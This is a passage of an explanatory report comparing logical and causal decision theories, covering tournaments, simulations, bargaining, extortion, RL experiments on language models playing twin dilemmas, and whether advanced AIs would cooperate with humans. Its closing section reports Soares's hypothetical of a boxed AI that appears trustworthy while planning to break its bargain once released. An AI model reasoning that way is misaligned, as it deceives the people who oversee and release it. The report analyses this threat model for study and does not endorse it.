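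Yudkowsky concedes that this example is enough "to technically refute" the general claim that LDT does well on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT does. He also grants that the tournament seems a natural situation in which a CDT agent could earn more. This concession matters more than the one about the orphanage, because Omega singles out one algorithm for punishment, while the tournament needs only a large majority of LDT players who cannot recognise the CDT agent.

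### Defecting to discourage CDT players

LDT players might try to remove the advantage by defecting whenever a CDT player is present. In the three-player game, the two AIs could adopt this policy before you choose your program. If you expected them to follow it, you would submit a timeless program, which would get you 5, rather than a CDT program, which would get you 1. An agent that chooses whole policies can count this effect on your choice as a benefit of the threat.

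The threat works only if whoever makes CDT players responds to it. A player who uses CDT because of a random mutation will exist regardless of the threat. In the large tournament, each LDT player would then lose 97 points by carrying out the threat and achieve nothing. It is also unclear who should back down if the designer is as determined to submit a CDT program as the LDT players are to carry out their threat.

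In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) still counts the problem as unsolved. In this version, many LDT agents and a few unidentified CDT agents are paired at random, and the CDT agents do better. One reader replied that people always gain when they know their choices are not linked to others' choices but the others think they are, just as people gain from being able to cheat undetected. Another compared the CDT agent to a rock in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers drive at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sensible driver swerves for a rock, so the rock "wins". Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory. A CDT agent in this population seems to have a good reason not to adopt LDT, which makes it harder to call LDT a clear advance.

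### What happens when players have some information

Topper simulated populations in which players could partly recognise one another. The first had equal numbers of FDT agents, Cooperators and Defectors, and the Defectors represented CDT agents. Before each game, each player received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time and otherwise named one of the other two types at random. The FDT agents also knew how common each type was, and they worked out that they should cooperate only when the signal was "FDT".

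With the payoffs given earlier (7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection), the FDT agents' expected score in the first generation is 6.8, compared with 6.1 for the CDT agents and 3.1 for the Cooperators. The FDT agents' whole advantage comes from meeting each other. Against Defectors and Cooperators they do slightly worse than CDT agents, because they sometimes mistake an opponent for another FDT agent.

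Topper then ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 750 generations. In each generation, 1% of agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65%. The x − y test gives nearly the same threshold. If the Cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common, an FDT agent that sees an "FDT" signal needs its opponent to be an FDT agent that received the same signal. The chance of this passes one half when the signal is about 64% accurate.

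Topper also started a population with a large CDT majority, and the FDT agents still took over. But when Topper turned off mutation, the ratio stayed at around nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. While FDT agents were rare, they defected like everyone else and so scored no higher. Random mutation made them more common until cooperating became worthwhile. This is weaker evidence for FDT than a takeover driven by higher scores would have been.

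Topper concludes that FDT never does worse than CDT and that CDT agents cannot invade an FDT population. Dai's tournament is a counterexample to the first claim, and the second depends on a simplification that Topper acknowledges. The simulated FDT agents defect whenever the signal reads "Defector", even in an all-FDT population. If 99% of the population were FDT agents, an opponent with that signal would still be an FDT agent about 85% of the time. FDT agents who took this into account would do best to cooperate with everyone. A rare CDT agent would then earn nearly 10 a game to their 7, and CDT agents would spread until FDT agents did better by heeding the signal again.

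### Why common knowledge matters

When two FDT agents meet in Topper's first generation, both cooperate only 81% of the time. In 18% of their games one of them receives a wrong signal and defects, and in the remaining 1% both do. Having the same algorithm does not guarantee mutual cooperation, because each agent's move depends on what it believes about the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both LDT players. Alice knows that Bob follows LDT, but Bob has been misinformed and thinks Alice follows CDT, so he defects. If Alice knows about Bob's mistake, she realises that cooperating would not change his move, and she defects too.

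Correcting Bob's mistake may not help. If Alice doesn't hear about the correction, she still expects him to defect, so she still defects. Bob can foresee this, so he defects as well. Each now knows that the other is an LDT player, yet both defect because Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this about her.

Common knowledge rules out such failures at every level. If both players know that they use the same algorithm, know that the other knows it, and so on, they are in the same position and can expect to reach the same answer. Players don't need complete certainty about their opponent, though. Dai's LDT players cooperate without knowing whom they face, because they all know the make-up of the tournament.

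## How agents built on different decision theories would deal with one another

### When both players move at once

Suppose it is common knowledge which theory each player follows. In the simultaneous one-shot game, the payoffs then depend on the pairing.

| Pairing | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two CDT agents | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| An LDT agent and a CDT agent | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Two LDT agents | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |

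An LDT agent averages a payoff of 1 + *f* per game, where *f* is the fraction of its opponents that follow LDT, while a CDT agent averages 1. CDT agents did better than LDT agents in Dai's tournament because the LDT agents there could not recognise them.

### When the CDT agent moves first

In a turn-based version of the one-shot game, with the same payoffs, the CDT agent moves first and the LDT agent sees that move before replying. The CDT agent can also predict how the LDT agent would reply to each move.

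The LDT agent chooses a policy, which here consists of one reply to cooperation and one reply to defection. There are four such policies.

| LDT agent's policy | CDT agent's payoff if it cooperates | CDT agent's payoff if it defects | CDT agent's move | LDT agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | Defect | 0 |
| Cooperate only if the CDT agent does | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 |
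| Cooperate only if the CDT agent defects | 0 | 3 | Defect | 0 |

When the CDT agent moves first, the LDT agent does best by cooperating only if the CDT agent does, which earns it 2 instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. The CDT agent predicts the LDT agent's reply before moving, so its move depends on the LDT agent's policy, unlike in the simultaneous game. It has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate, because its move causes the reply.

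Once the CDT agent has cooperated, the LDT agent could defect and take 3. A CDT agent moving second would do so, since the other player's move is already in the past. A first player who foresaw this would defect, so two CDT agents get only 1 each even when they take turns. The LDT agent keeps to its policy and cooperates, for the same reason that it pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. A CDT agent moving first is therefore better off facing an LDT agent than another CDT agent.

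If the CDT agent could not predict the LDT agent's reply, its move would not depend on the LDT agent's policy, so the LDT agent would do best to defect whatever move it saw.

If the LDT agent moves first, the CDT agent sees its move and defects either way, so the LDT agent defects too, as it does in the simultaneous game.

### Who gets the gains

If the LDT agent can randomise, it can do better than 2. Suppose it always defects if the CDT agent defects, but cooperates with probability *r* if the CDT agent cooperates. The CDT agent then expects 2*r* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates whenever *r* is more than one half. The LDT agent gets 2 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, an average of 3 − *r*.

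If *r* is two thirds, the LDT agent averages 7/3 and the CDT agent 4/3. Lowering *r* to just above one half raises the LDT agent's average to almost 2.5 and leaves the CDT agent with barely more than it would get from mutual defection.

Arbital derives the 7/3 and 4/3 split from a repeated game whose players don't know which round is the last. The LDT agent cooperates in two rounds out of three as long as the CDT agent always cooperates, and defects forever if the CDT agent defects once. The CDT agent gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 every three rounds if it goes along with this and 3 if it refuses, so it goes along, and the LDT agent gets 7 every three rounds.

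The Ultimatum Game isolates the problem of dividing gains. One player, the Proposer, suggests how to split $10, and the other, the Responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the Responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the standard analysis, with offers in whole dollars, the Proposer offers $1 and the Responder takes it, because $1 is better than nothing.

According to Arbital, an LDT agent gets $9 from a CDT agent in either role of the Ultimatum Game if they have common knowledge of each other's code. As Proposer, the LDT agent offers $1, which the CDT agent accepts. As Responder, it adopts a policy of rejecting anything below $9. The CDT Proposer foresees this and offers $9, since keeping $1 is the best it can do. If the Proposer knew nothing about this policy, the LDT agent would gain nothing by refusing a $1 offer and should accept it.

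Arbital presents the $9 as what happens "when rationality meets irrationality". One could equally describe it as the reward for being able to commit. A CDT agent that could reliably bind itself in advance could make the same demands. An LDT agent doesn't need to bind itself, because it carries out its chosen policy even when a different act would now pay more.

That ability is less useful when both players have it. Two LDT agents who each insist on $9 get nothing, and nobody has derived from first principles what they should do instead. Yudkowsky's informal suggestion, which Arbital reports, is that a Responder who considers $5 fair should always accept $5 or more and should accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with this probability:

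$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01}$$

The Responder accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time, so the Proposer expects $4.98 from trying to keep $6. Offering $3 gives the Proposer an expected $4.97. With an exponent of exactly 1, every low offer would have an expected value of $5 to the Proposer. The extra 0.01 makes each low offer slightly worse for the Proposer than a fair one. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness can still usually make a deal.

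The drawback is that they sometimes end up with nothing, which both would regret afterwards. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against inferring from such regret that very intelligent agents would avoid conflict. A strategy can be the best one available when an agent chooses it and still turn out badly for everyone.

### Extortion and blackmail

Arbital also describes a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, "Nuke", which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. A CDT agent moves first and can predict the reply of an LDT agent, which moves second. The LDT agent adopts the policy of defecting if the CDT agent cooperates and nuking otherwise. The CDT agent would get 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so it cooperates. The LDT agent gets 3, and the CDT agent gets less than it would have from mutual defection.

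The same reasoning can be turned against an LDT agent. Suppose a cleverer opponent works out which policy the LDT agent will choose and nukes unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Under the LDT formula, the agent surrenders because every other policy leads to −100. Arbital acknowledges that an agent following the formula as written resists only simple blackmailers, who give up when they foresee a refusal. Arbital holds that a sound theory would refuse the cleverer ones too, but it has no formula that does so in general.

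One proposal is to make blackmail unprofitable without always refusing it. If 2 is the fair payoff, an LDT agent facing a blackmailer could cooperate 98.8% of the time and nuke the other 1.2% of the time. A blackmailer who defects would then average about 1.76, less than it could have had by cooperating. But Arbital points out that such a small penalty might not deter someone who expects other victims to give in. Blackmail is also hard to define. An agent might claim that it simply enjoys nuking things and that fairness requires others to pay it to stop.

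An LDT agent can predict how a CDT agent will respond to a threat and exploit that response. But against an opponent that reasons about its own choice of policy, LDT's present formula can leave the LDT agent open to the same kind of exploitation. This weakens the case that LDT agents would reliably come out ahead.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A CDT agent that expected to face such games would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. In an example on Arbital, a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite its own code at 7 a.m. Rewriting is a physical act with causal consequences, so the agent can use CDT to choose its successor. LDT's proponents call this successor Son-of-CDT.

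Suppose an agent chooses its own code at 7 a.m., someone copies it at 8, and it later has to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Both players will get 2 if the chosen code cooperates with later copies, and 1 if it defects. The choice of code causes the copy's move, so even a causal decision theorist should choose code that cooperates.

If the copy is instead made at 6 a.m., it will also rewrite itself at 7, and because it reasons identically, it will choose identical code. But neither agent's rewrite causes the other's, so each treats the other's future move as fixed and writes a successor that defects. The successors get 1 each, even though they are as similar to each other as the players in the 8 a.m. case.

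The cut-off applies to predictors too. Son-of-CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined it after 7, and two boxes if before. It would also cooperate with an agent that read its new code and cooperated only with cooperators, for the same reason that a CDT programmer might submit PrudentBot. A CDT agent that can modify itself may therefore behave much like an LDT agent towards anyone who inspects it after the change.

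A comment on the essay *Can you control the past* concludes that a CDT agent cannot really fix itself, because its successor still ignores correlations that existed before the change. Causal decision theorists would not regard this as a fault, because they think these correlations give the agent no influence over anything. They can also accept that an agent should sometimes arrange to act irrationally later, which LDT's proponents consider an awkward thing for a theory of rationality to recommend. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent pays an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes, and then, once the predictor has left, would pay to send the assistant away.

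### Language models and their copies

Language models make the copy case less hypothetical, since companies can run many instances of one model at once. Unlike the copies discussed so far, two instances given the same prompt can make different moves, because they share the same probability *p* of cooperating but each draws its own move at random. With the standard payoffs, each instance's expected payoff is 1 + *p*. An LDT agent that treats *p* as the output of its algorithm would therefore set *p* to 1 and always cooperate.

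An EDT agent might not cooperate with another instance of the same model. Suppose it initially considers every value of *p*, the probability that an instance cooperates, equally likely. Its own cooperation then raises the chance that the other instance cooperates to only two thirds, and its own defection lowers that chance to one third. It defects because this difference of one third is less than the one half needed to make cooperating worthwhile. It would cooperate if it were sure that instances of the model either always cooperate or never do.

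Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines algorithms that learn by estimating the value of each action, in environments that react to the agent's policy. Such an algorithm can settle only on a policy whose actions are still the best available after the environment has responded to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, it can settle only on defection, because defecting scores higher if the copy is going to cooperate. In some other problems of this type, the algorithm never settles on any policy.

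*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) tested whether such training also changes what Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says about decision theory. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot dilemma against another instance of Kimi with the same prompt. In one, two market stalls choose whether to hold their prices or slash them. The basic payoffs were those used in this report, each lowered by 1, so mutual cooperation earned 1 and mutual defection 0. Some prompts raised the reward for defecting alone from 2 to 10. No prompt used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

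At each step of training, Kimi produced 16 responses to a prompt. The researchers scored each response by the average payoff its move would have earned against the other 15, then reinforced or discouraged it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 90% of a large group cooperate. A cooperator then averages 0.8 and a defector 1.8, so training makes defection more likely. The same is true at any other mixture. Training gradually pushed Kimi towards universal defection, which earns every instance 0, whereas universal cooperation would have earned each 1.

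After 70 training steps, Kimi's stated views had also changed. When asked 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. In 18 of 20 trials, it said that cooperating in a dilemma against a twin is irrational, compared with none of 20 before training.

They also used 130 questions about attitudes from a benchmark that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Twenty-four answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. Of those 24 questions, only three were about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, seven involved a predictor, and others were about different games or decision theory in the abstract, so the change reached well beyond the game Kimi had practised.

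It is less clear that Kimi learned to reason causally. Two commenters thought FDT would probably also recommend defecting in the experiment. Scores measured against the group's average always add up to zero, so if every response cooperated, none would be reinforced. A model trying to be reinforced would therefore be playing a different game from the one in the prompt. One of the commenters suggested that Kimi might have moved towards CDT because people associate it with defecting and it offers the most straightforward argument for doing so.

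The direction of the effect also depends on how developers assign rewards. If they rewarded both instances for their combined score, mutual cooperation would earn 2, cooperation by only one instance 1, and mutual defection 0, so training would favour cooperation. A comment on Redwood Research's blog describes another exception, in which the two instances' random draws are fixed to match. Cooperators would then meet only cooperators and would outscore defectors.

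The researchers think companies are unlikely to train their models on games this close to the twin dilemma, and they have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Other models' stated views currently lean against CDT. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 trials, and more capable models have generally been less sympathetic to CDT. A co-developer of the benchmark took this as evidence that AI companies were not yet doing much of the kind of multi-agent training that would favour CDT.

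These findings are mostly about models' stated views. A model that names FDT as the correct theory might still defect against its copy when it could gain by doing so, and one that names CDT might have learned to cooperate with its team. Commenters on the study disagreed about what commercial pressure would produce. One expected companies to make sure their own AIs coordinate. Another replied that Son-of-CDT would be enough for that. A third replied that training models to cooperate with their copies would more likely push them towards FDT or EDT, the theories they already associate with such cooperation.

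### Whether advanced AIs would cooperate with humans

If advanced AIs followed LDT and could read one another's code, they might cooperate widely among themselves. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the FDT paper, argues that they would not extend this cooperation to humans, although some people have hoped they would. An LDT agent would treat humans as it treats a CDT agent in the one-shot game, unless the humans' choices depended on its own.

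Soares considers an AI that is locked in a box and wants only to make paperclips. People offer to release it if it will later leave them half the universe. Let *x* be the chance that they release an AI that would keep the bargain, and *y* the chance that they release one that would break it. The AI expects to get *x*/2 of the universe if it would keep the bargain and *y* if it would break it, so it should keep the bargain only if *x* is more than twice *y*.

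Soares expects *x* and *y* to be nearly equal. People who cannot read the AI's mind might guess that it has a 50% chance of being honest and decide to take the gamble. They would then release it whether or not it was honest, so honesty would gain it nothing. The AI would have some incentive to make itself easy to understand, but a stronger one to look trustworthy while planning to break the deal. Soares thinks that if people understood minds well enough to tell the difference, they could probably build an AI that wanted to help them in the first place.

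One reply is that people could ask for less. If the AI must give up only a fraction *s* of its resources, it should keep the bargain whenever *y* is less than (1 − *s*)*x*, so a tiny difference between *x* and *y* would secure a tiny share. One star system is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. Soares answers that a superintelligence could study the people who released it and become confident, even to that degree, that they had not been looking at anything that would reveal its intentions. This is the most speculative step in the argument because it requires extraordinary certainty about human behaviour.

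People might also threaten that, if they survived, they would run many copies of the AI and punish the copies if the original had refused to share. Soares expects an LDT agent to ignore this threat, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. But that prediction relies on a resistance to blackmail that Arbital's formula does not yet provide. Soares describes the prediction as a strong guess about the opponents such an AI would expect to meet.

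*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* summarises a different objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice to humans, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. An AI that cared even slightly about people might spare them without any bargain. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that having little to lose by doing something is not in itself a reason to do it. Leaving Earth its sunlight would cost a superintelligence about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income, which Yudkowsky compares to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. This answers people who expect an AI to be generous merely because it would lose little, but not Christiano, whose AI would have a reason to be generous. Soares accepts that such an AI would behave differently,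 but thinks that giving an AI real compassion is about as hard as the whole problem of making it share human goals.
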